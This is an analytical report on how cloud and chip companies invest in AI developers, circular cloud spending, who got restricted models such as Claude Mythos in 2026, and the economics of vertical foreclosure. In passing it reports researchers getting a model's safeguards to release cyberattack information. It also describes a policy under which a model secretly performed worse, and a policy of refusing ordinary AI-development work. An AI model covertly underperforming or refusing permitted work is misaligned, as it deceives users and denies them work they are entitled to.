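Microsoft has stakes in both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity. Microsoft also joined the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing. Lichtenberg does not say how much Microsoft bought in that sale or how large its total stake in Anthropic is.

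Nvidia took part in the same sale and, according to InfoQ, accounted for $30 billion of OpenAI's February funding round. It designs most of the chips that developers compete for and does not rely on reselling their models, so it mainly gains shares and demand for its products. Neither investment is publicly known to include a licence or early access to a model. The Japanese investment company SoftBank also contributed $30 billion to OpenAI's round, without any announced right to OpenAI's technology.

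The chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. For them, too, the visible benefit is a link to a large customer.

Company accounts fill few of the gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, counting investments and supply contracts separately. Both sides named only four of these relationships, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Nvidia's 2026 filings did not name Anthropic. Even when both sides report the same deal, their figures can differ. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes were $15.7 billion apart.

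### Circular spending

In all three partnerships the FTC studied, the developer committed to buy cloud services from its investor, an arrangement FTC staff called circular spending. In Amazon's first deal with Anthropic, for example, Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Amazon would get the cash back as revenue and keep its stake, so its real cost was providing the cloud services. Amazon's cloud sales would also look larger, partly because Amazon had financed them.

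This arrangement also limits the investor's losses. One provider reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could rent the servers to somebody else or use them itself. Internal documents suggested that multiple companies considered investments and cloud contracts linked, and one put a large cloud commitment first in its list of reasons for the partnerships. A provider had said publicly, however, that separate teams handled the two.

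The 2026 commitments are far larger, both in dollars and relative to the investments. The 2024 figures below are from the FTC, and the later ones are from Lichtenberg, Business Chief, Amazon's announcement and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

| Investor and developer | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment to the investor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 2024 | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the second $4 billion invested |
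| Google in Anthropic, 2024 | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |
| Amazon in Anthropic, November 2026 | About $18 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic, November 2026 | About $33 billion | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic, November 2026 | Up to $5 billion, plus an undisclosed sum at the listing | At least $44.9 billion |
| Amazon in OpenAI, February 2026 | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion: an earlier $38 billion agreement and $100 billion more over eight years |

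Anthropic's commitment to Amazon is now about six times what Amazon has invested, so most of the money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. The investor still gets its own cash back, but a guaranteed long-term buyer is now probably worth more to it than that cash. Sean points out, though, that Anthropic owes payments only as the cloud providers deliver capacity, so a provider that builds too slowly is not guaranteed the full amount.

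Amazon gains two of the industry's most demanding customers for its Trainium chips, which compete with Nvidia's. OpenAI's commitment includes about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and Anthropic's April deal with Amazon covered up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

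Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to circular financing, in which a supplier funds purchases of its own product. Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. The contract forbids paying out any of that sum in cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, but the rate is 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. Anthropic gets chips before it has to pay for them, and Broadcom gains a large customer but takes on the risk that Anthropic cannot pay.

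### Who holds what

The table shows what was publicly known in early December 2026. "Undisclosed" means no figure or term is publicly known, so a right may exist even where the table lists none.

| Investor and developer | Stake | Kind of access | Exclusivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27 percent in December 2025; probably lower now | Licence to models and products through 2032; new products first on Azure | Licence non-exclusive since April 2026; length of Azure's head start undisclosed |
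| Amazon in OpenAI | Percentage undisclosed; up to $50 billion, partly conditional | Resale of models; jointly developed agent system; customised models for Amazon's products | Sole third-party distributor of Frontier under the February 2026 terms; current status unconfirmed |
| Nvidia in OpenAI | Percentage undisclosed; $30 billion in the February 2026 round | Undisclosed | None known |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | Percentage undisclosed; $30 billion in the February 2026 round | Undisclosed | None known |
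| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6 percent, non-voting; 23.6 percent if all notes convert | Resale of Claude; work on chip design; access to technology and parity terms undisclosed | None known; Anthropic calls Amazon its primary training partner |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4 percent, non-voting | Resale of Claude; access to technology and parity terms undisclosed | None known |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Percentage undisclosed | Resale of Claude; other terms undisclosed | None known |
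| Nvidia in Anthropic | Percentage undisclosed | Undisclosed | None known |

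## Who received the restricted models of 2026?

Investors' contracts are mostly secret, but in 2026 developers began naming some of the organisations that could use models they would not sell to everyone. Those names allow a rough check on whether shareholders got priority.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a selected group of organisations a preview of a new model, Claude Mythos, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and withheld it from everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the restriction to the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers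 to build similar models soon, and wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix its flaws before attackers found them.

Anthropic named eleven partners and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. It offered up to $100 million of free usage across the programme, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. The partners were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

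The early access may have been worth more than the free usage. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model with the highest scores yet on a range of coding tests. Anthropic described the partners' work as defensive security and did not say publicly whether they could also use the model to write ordinary software. If they could, they had a better programming tool than their competitors for about two months, until Anthropic released a version to the public. Many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

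### Did ownership decide the list?

Six of the eleven named partners already owned part of Anthropic. Amazon and Google were its largest corporate shareholders. Anthropic had listed Cisco's investment arm as a backer of its March 2025 funding round and JPMorganChase as a backer of its February 2026 round, which also included money from Microsoft and Nvidia. The reasons in the last column are inferred from what each organisation does, since Anthropic did not explain its choices individually.

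| Launch partner | Stake in Anthropic in April 2026 | Likely security reason for including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Web Services | Yes, through Amazon | Largest cloud provider |
| Google | Yes | Android, the Chrome browser and a large cloud business |
| Microsoft | Yes | Windows and Azure |
| Nvidia | Yes | Chips and software in most AI data centres |
| Cisco | Yes | Network equipment |
| JPMorganChase | Yes | Largest US bank |
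| Apple | None known | iPhone and Mac operating systems |
| Broadcom | None known; it bought shares in November 2026 | Chips and widely used data-centre software |
| CrowdStrike | None known | Security software |
| Palo Alto Networks | None known | Firewalls and other security products |
| Linux Foundation | None known | Support for Linux and other open-source projects |

Any serious attempt to secure the world's software would almost certainly include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whoever owned Anthropic. The companies rich enough to buy billions of dollars of its shares are largely the ones with the most widely used software, so choosing companies for their software would produce much the same list as choosing them for their investment. Six out of eleven is therefore less striking than it would be if Anthropic had drawn the names at random from large companies.

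Companies did not need an equity stake to get access, since Apple and two security companies got it with no known stake. A stake did not guarantee a named place either. Salesforce's venture arm had backed Anthropic since 2023, but Salesforce was not among the eleven named companies, although it could have been one of the 40 unnamed ones.

A stake could still have helped indirectly. Anthropic's engineers already worked closely with Amazon's and Google's, and a company planning a confidential programme will probably start with people it knows. A stake might also have decided some borderline cases. The best evidence on that would be the identities of the 40 unnamed organisations, about four-fifths of the initial group, and a list of the applicants Anthropic turned down.

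The public list of eleven partners did not include OpenAI, Meta or Oracle, and all eleven have their headquarters in the US. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group did not represent several industries well, including power, water and healthcare.

Shareholders had a clearer advantage in selling the model than in using it. Participants could access Mythos Preview through Anthropic's API or through the cloud platforms of three shareholders, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Participants whose systems ran on another company's cloud had to get access from one of these four companies.

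On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This time Anthropic published a rough criterion, which was that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. It said that for most of the new partners, such an attack would affect more than 100 million people. Ownership is not part of the test, but very few small companies could pass it.

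### Amazon's warning and the June shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next version in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it described as the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that blocked a wide range of cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

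Part of the explanation was a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with senior officials the day before. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback, while Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Other companies may also have warned the government, since Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions warnings from "Amazon and other companies".

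Anthropic and the White House disagreed about how serious the flaw was and how the order came about. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had received no earlier notice of a security threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safeguard, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

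There is little evidence that Amazon used privileged access as an investor against a company it competes with. Fable 5 had been on public sale for two days when Jassy spoke to officials, so any paying customer could have run similar tests. The shutdown also hurt Amazon, which resold Claude and had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. Amazon had competing models to sell, but a few weeks of extra sales would hardly have justified the risk to its investment.

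Amazon's real privilege seems to have been that officials listened to it. A small security company with the same finding would probably have reported it to Anthropic and waited. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, but its warning reportedly contributed to an order that took Anthropic's best models off the market.

The government's legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the new reading holds, the government can decide who uses a commercial model without a new law, and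 neither a contract nor a shareholding would protect a customer.

### Who kept access and who got it back

Anthropic said the order affected only two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Glasswing members appear to have kept the older Mythos Preview. Roughly 50 organisations had the preview at launch. Anthropic invited another 150 on 2 June, but they had to meet its security requirements before getting access. It is unclear how many had done so by the time of the order on 12 June, so the number of members with access was somewhere between about 50 and 200.

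On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Semafor, which quotes the letter granting the exemption, reports that an annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. DW describes the group as a small number of American cybersecurity firms, but Semafor's description is more reliable because it follows the text of the letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic.

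Nationality mattered far more than ownership at this stage. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. Semafor reports that US officials had worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, criticised the selection of US companies, telling reporters that "no one knows how these companies are picked", according to Hiru News.

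The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to models that matter for national security, and to tell them quickly about serious flaws in its safeguards. It put Fable 5 back on its own services on 1 July and said that Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds would follow as soon as possible. Anthropic therefore planned to serve its direct customers before its shareholders' customers. A strict parity clause, like the one the FTC found in at least one partnership, would normally forbid this, so Anthropic's contracts either lack one or make exceptions for emergencies.

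Anthropic also began drafting an industry standard for judging the severity of flaws in a model's safeguards. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as partners, along with other Glasswing members, and invited more companies to join. Such a standard could influence when a developer has to withdraw a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all own shares in Anthropic and compete with it.

### Restricted models from OpenAI and Google

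OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick cleared Mythos 5. OpenAI said the government had requested the restriction, which it called a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also been restricting its models for security work, giving unrestricted versions only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Neither account names the corporate partners, so the comparison of shareholders with non-shareholders cannot be repeated for OpenAI.

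Google differs because it is both a developer and a cloud provider, so its models reach customers without going through an outside investor. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and initially limited it to governments and trusted partners. Google did not publish its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

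Google was more open about its next programme, Fairwind. Flynn (2026), a Google vice president, writes in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies behind widely used technology platforms. Participants must limit the restricted model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, to their internal security teams. Flynn describes the members as Google Cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners. A hospital that keeps its systems with Amazon might therefore have to become a Google customer to join, so commercial ties can influence access even without an equity stake.

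Google has also given selected users early access to general-purpose models. It supplied Gemini 4 Argon to selected Fairwind defenders before general release, according to a Korean article mainly about Anthropic's access rules (박, 2026, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first on its overall index on 28 October, when only selected users had access to it.

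The restriction on Carbon is more interesting commercially because Carbon is also good at ordinary office work, whereas a model built for finding vulnerabilities is useful mainly to security teams. In the comparison Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, Carbon scored 53.9 percent on a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4 percent. Companies with early access could have used Carbon in any department.

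### Access to Mythos in December 2026

Anthropic widened access in stages. From 21 August, corporate customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Users never instruct the model directly. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that this is much safer, because a malicious user who receives only a patch cannot steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic also began helping selected security companies build Mythos 5 into products they sell.

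On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given vetted security teams weaker models with fewer restrictions. Organisations can now apply for one of three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating breaches and analysing malicious software. Security companies, infrastructure operators and individual researchers can apply.
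- Red Team Access also permits simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can get it.
- Specialized Access permits the riskiest kinds of testing and is for bodies such as allied governments, major banks and companies that test critical safety systems.

All three levels include Mythos models, and each higher level has stricter identity checks and security rules. According to 박, only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 before October.

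The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams can apply for it through the Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a similar programme for the life sciences. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

Most companies now lose very little by not having access to the restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as identical to the public Fable 5.2 apart from its safeguards, which mainly affect work in cybersecurity and biology. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 percent. A software company not interested in finding vulnerabilities can buy almost the same product for the same price. In April, by contrast, the best model such a company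 could buy from Anthropic was clearly weaker than the one the Glasswing partners had.

### The case for restriction, and who gains from it

The security argument for holding Mythos back was strong in April. A tool that finds thousands of unknown flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and defenders need time to write a fix and get people to install it. The independent software developer Willison (2026) accepted this argument on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic counted more than 129,000 vulnerabilities found by partners between April and July, about 33,000 of them high-risk, according to the Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026).

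By June Anthropic was describing verification and patching, rather than finding flaws, as the bottleneck. In October, when it launched a further programme for infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". This weakens the argument for limiting access to a short list of organisations. If organisations cannot patch fast enough, a head start is less useful than it seemed, and more of them need help. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

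The main objection is that choosing recipients for security reasons still rewards incumbents. Anthropic looked for organisations whose failure would harm the most people, which in practice means the companies with the most users. Those companies received a stronger model and a share of $100 million in free usage, although most of the named ones could easily have paid. An honest selection with no bias towards shareholders would have had much the same effect.

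Early members have also kept some of their advantage. According to 정, when the October levels replaced Glasswing, existing members moved to the highest level without a new procedure, while new applicants go through vetting that involves the US government. This difference can reasonably be defended, since members had already met Anthropic's security requirements and had months of experience with the model. But an equally careful newcomer now faces a longer process than a company that Anthropic happened to choose in the spring.

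The effect is probably greatest among security companies, because the model is part of their product. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from April at the latest. A smaller competitor outside Glasswing could get Anthropic's weaker models with fewer restrictions, but it could not apply for Mythos until October. That left it six months behind in a year when customers were unusually worried about attacks by AI. It is unknown whether any customers switched suppliers as a result.

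## When does a stake in a developer make it pay to shut out rivals?

A cloud provider that owns part of a developer often competes with the developer's other customers. Microsoft and many smaller companies sell assistants that use OpenAI's models. If the smaller companies lost access to them, some of their users would move to Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. But Microsoft would also lose money, because it owns part of OpenAI, whose sales would fall.

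Economists call this tactic vertical foreclosure. A firm harms its rivals by withholding an input they need, making it worse or raising its price, or by cutting off their access to customers. The tactic is "vertical" because the supplier and its customers work at different layers of the industry.

### Ability, incentive and effect

Competition authorities in the UK and the EU usually look for three things before they object to a deal on these grounds:

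- Ability: the company can hurt its rivals by restricting the input. It cannot if they would quickly find a good substitute, or if somebody else decides who gets the input.
- Incentive: the company would earn more from the customers it wins than it would lose on the sales it gives up.
- Effect: competition as a whole would suffer, for example through higher prices or worse products. If one rival loses its supply and ten others still compete hard, customers may hardly notice.

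A supplier can refuse to serve a rival, degrade the service or delay access to it. Refusal ends all revenue from the rival, and the rival notices at once. Degrading the service, for example with lower usage limits or a weaker version of the model, keeps most of that revenue. The rival may also blame its own engineers for the poor results and be slow to look for another supplier.

Giving rivals late access, rather than none, can still matter a lot when models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A rival that received each version three months late would have got 5.1 only after 5.2 was out.

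### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An investor in a model developer sells an application that uses the developer's model. A rival application uses the same model and has 1 million users, and the developer earns $10 on each.

If the rival loses access to the model, 20 percent of its users move to the investor's product, where each is worth $20 to the investor. The developer still earns its $10 on each of them. The other 80 percent choose products that use another company's model, or stop using AI for the task.

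The investor therefore gains $4 million (200,000 users at $20 each), and the developer loses $8 million (800,000 users at $10 each). Refusal is profitable for the investor if it bears less than $4 million of the developer's loss.

| Investor's share of the developer's profits | Gain on its own product | Its share of the developer's loss | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 percent | $4 million | $0 | $4 million gain |
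| 25 percent | $4 million | $2 million | $2 million gain |
| 50 percent | $4 million | $4 million | Break-even |
| 100 percent | $4 million | $8 million | $4 million loss |

An investor that controlled the decision and received 25 percent of the developer's profits would cut the rival off, while a full owner would keep supplying it.

In general, the break-even share is (d × g) ÷ ((1 − d) × p), where d is the fraction of the rival's users who would switch to the investor's product, g is what each switching user is worth to the investor, and p is what each user is worth to the developer.

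The result is very sensitive to d, which is hard to estimate before a cut-off happens. If only 10 percent of users switched, the break-even share would fall to about 22 percent, and the investor with 25 percent would lose money by refusing. If more than a third switched, even an investor that owned the whole developer would profit by refusing.

Delaying a rival's access can be profitable even when refusing it is not. Suppose the rival gets each new model three months late and loses 100,000 users as a result. Because these users want the newest model, perhaps 40 percent of them choose the investor's product, which already has it. The investor gains $800,000 and the developer loses $600,000, so an investor that owned the whole developer would be $200,000 better off. An investor with 25 percent of the developer's profits would make $650,000 from the delay, but it would still prefer to refuse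 access because that earns it $2 million.

### Profit share and control

The investor with a 25 percent share profits at the expense of the other shareholders, who bear $6 million of the developer's loss and get none of the gain. Without control, the investor would need the developer to agree, and managers who look after all the shareholders would refuse. The investor could not profitably pay the developer to agree, because the developer would need at least $8 million and the investor's product gains only $4 million.

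Partial ownership can therefore be worse for rivals than a full takeover. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) analyses stakes between competitors and separates financial interest (a share of the profits) from corporate control (power over decisions). In its model, a company that controls a competitor's prices but owns only part of it can do more harm than a complete merger, because it bears only part of the cost. In an extreme case, the company would stop selling the competitor's product. The same reasoning applies to a supplier and its customers.

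Partial control can be modeled by supposing that the developer's managers give extra weight to one investor's interests. In the example, refusal makes the investor $2 million better off and the other shareholders $6 million worse off, so the managers would refuse only if they valued a dollar for the investor more than three times as much as a dollar for the other shareholders. A quarter of the votes would probably not produce that much bias. An investor that also supplied most of the developer's money and computing capacity might come closer.

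O'Brien (2019) writes in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* that it is not settled how ownership translates into control. This is especially hard to judge for stakes in frontier developers. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic far below the break-even share in the example, so they might well gain from cutting off a rival, but their non-voting shares do not let them order Anthropic to do it. Any influence they have probably comes from the computing capacity they supply and the customers they bring.

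A contract can give an investor control that its shares do not. An exclusivity clause can let the investor decide a single question, such as which clouds may sell the model, without controlling the rest of the business. The developer has to agree to the clause, but may do so willingly if enough of the rival's users would switch. If 40 percent of them switched in the example, the investor would gain $8 million and the developer would lose $6 million. A payment of $7 million from the investor to the developer would then leave each $1 million better off, even if the investor owned no shares.

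### Other income from the developer

Real investors earn money from developers in several ways, some of which make foreclosure less attractive. A revenue share works like a larger stake. Suppose the investor in the example took 20 percent of the developer's income and owned 25 percent of what was left. Ignoring costs, it would receive $4 of every $10 the developer earned, and its gain from refusing the rival would fall from $2 million to $0.8 million.

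A cloud provider is also paid to run the model. If the investor with the 25 percent stake made $3 per user that way, it would lose another $2.4 million when 800,000 users left, so it would lose money overall by shutting out rivals.

Guaranteed spending weakens this restraint, because Amazon would collect most of Anthropic's committed spending even if Anthropic lost some customers, as long as Anthropic could still pay.

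Foreclosure also costs an investor less when it owns stakes in several developers. Microsoft and Amazon each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose half of the 800,000 lost users moved to products that use a second developer's model, and the investor also received 25 percent of that developer's profits. At $10 of profit per user, it would recover $1 million, so refusal would earn it $3 million instead of $2 million.

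### What developers have done for themselves

In the best-documented cases so far, a developer cut off its own competitors. There is no public evidence that its investors asked it to.

In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding-assistant startup Windsurf less than a week's notice before sharply cutting its direct access to two Claude models. It did so mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. But Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) points out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. The purchase later fell through. Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code, which some of Windsurf's users might have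 chosen instead.

Kaplan also mentioned limited computing capacity. This could be a genuine reason, but a shortage also makes refusal cheaper, because a developer with full servers can sell the freed capacity to someone else. If those sales recovered $6 of every $10 lost, the loss to the developer in the example would fall from $8 million to $3.2 million, and even a full owner would gain from refusing. Kaplan said new capacity was coming from Amazon, so an investor was helping to end the shortage.

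Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code in tests before the launch of GPT-5, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic's terms forbid customers to develop competing products with its models (The Decoder, *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*). OpenAI replied that it used the access for industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. The cut-off probably did little harm to competition, because OpenAI's products ran on its own models.

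Anthropic's limits on Fable 5 in June 2026 were a clearer example of degraded supply. They applied to "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would make the model less effective on such requests without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it.

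Ready, who runs a small travel startup, objected that ordinary software companies now train models too, such as the ones that rank search results. If one of these companies got a bad answer from Claude, it could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. The company would also keep paying, so hidden degradation costs the supplier much less than an open refusal.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). This figure is a poor measure of the effect on competition, because very few companies train frontier models and a rule that affected all of them could still affect only a tiny share of requests.

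After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible but kept them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Fable 5, explains the revised rules. In Claude's own apps, a weaker Opus model answers flagged requests and the app notifies the user. By default, the API blocks such requests and returns a reason. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals entirely.

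Anthropic's stated reason was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers that might build similarly dangerous systems without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how severe this risk was. However, one heading in the same document calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards", and the document also describes Anthropic's own staff using Mythos 5 for research and engineering.

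Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to this double standard. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering anyone else who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. The rule is weak evidence of motive, because a developer could have written it out of concern about either safety or competitors.

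Anthropic's investors do not seem to have benefited. The description of the limits mentions no exemption for shareholders, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own models, so the limits may have restricted them too. It is unclear whether the limits still apply in December 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's September system card for Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted subjects, but not AI development.

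A developer has more reason to restrict access to its models once it sells applications itself. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners weeks before it launched Claude Design. Just before the launch, Anthropic added so many features that the product competed directly with theirs. Figma withdrew from the partnership, and Anthropic's product chief left Figma's board. Meanwhile, Claude Code's revenue had overtaken that of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and of Cursor, whose maker is an Anthropic customer.

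Competing with a customer is not foreclosure, and The Decoder does not report that Anthropic withheld Claude from Figma. But a developer with its own application is like the full owner in the example. It decides whether to supply a rival and keeps all the gains, so with those figures it would profit from refusing if more than a third of the rival's users would switch to its product.

Customers can partly protect themselves by using other models. *“不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀* (卜), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from July 2026, describes startup founders turning to cheaper open models because they feared Anthropic might launch competing tools at any time. A developer cannot withdraw an open model that a customer has already downloaded. This makes it harder to shut out companies that build ordinary applications, but it is less help to a company whose product needs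 the strongest model available.

### What investors have done

The main case of an investor shutting out rivals is Microsoft's former exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. The contract gave Microsoft control of that one decision, so it could exclude other cloud providers without controlling OpenAI. Application companies were less affected because they could still buy access to the API.

Microsoft gave up that right in April 2026. It has a large claim on OpenAI's income through its equity and its share of revenue, and in the example, such an investor has less to gain from blocking sales. That claim was already large before 2026, so this can explain only part of the decision.

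Microsoft also buys models from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. According to reporting by The Information, cited in *Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026), customers were complaining in the summer of 2025 about Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying for Claude. Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and its commercial chief objected to the price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Claude did better.

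Microsoft added Claude to Office in September 2025, two months before it agreed to invest in Anthropic, so it did not need a stake to get access. By October 2026, Microsoft was on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year to use Claude in Copilot.

This is evidence against foreclosure by either company. Microsoft did not reserve Copilot for the developer it partly owned, and Anthropic sold its models to a company that competes with it in coding tools and office assistants. But Microsoft's licence gives OpenAI an advantage. Copilot uses software that picks the cheapest model able to do each task, and Microsoft can run OpenAI's models for free, so any other developer's models have to be better by enough to justify their price. As OpenAI's models caught up with Claude during 2026, Lamanna had Copilot rely on them more.

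Microsoft does not always favour companies it owns shares in. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that both companies want to rely less on outside AI.

### The case for exclusivity

Exclusive rights can also benefit customers, mainly by encouraging investors to fund training. A developer spends huge sums on a model before earning anything from it. An investor that finances the training can lose its money if the model disappoints, while rival clouds can wait and resell only the models that succeed. If every cloud could sell a successful model on equal terms, fewer investors would take the risk.

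This argument fits 2019 best, when OpenAI had little to sell and Microsoft was taking a real risk with its first $1 billion. It became weaker as the models succeeded, but Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host the API for more than three years after the release of ChatGPT.

By 2026, Amazon and Google were financing Anthropic, and SoftBank was financing OpenAI, on a far larger scale and without any publicly known exclusive rights. These investors may have received private terms nearly as valuable, but full exclusivity no longer seems necessary to raise the money.

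An early investor can also benefit from terms narrower than exclusivity. A revenue share pays Microsoft when OpenAI sells to other customers, and a head start of a few weeks helps Microsoft win business without keeping the model from other clouds for long.

Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing models has a similar justification. If rivals could cheaply copy a model by training on its answers (distillation), developers would have less reason to pay for training. But Fable 5 has a separate safeguard against distillation, so the need to prevent it does not justify refusing help with training systems or chip design.

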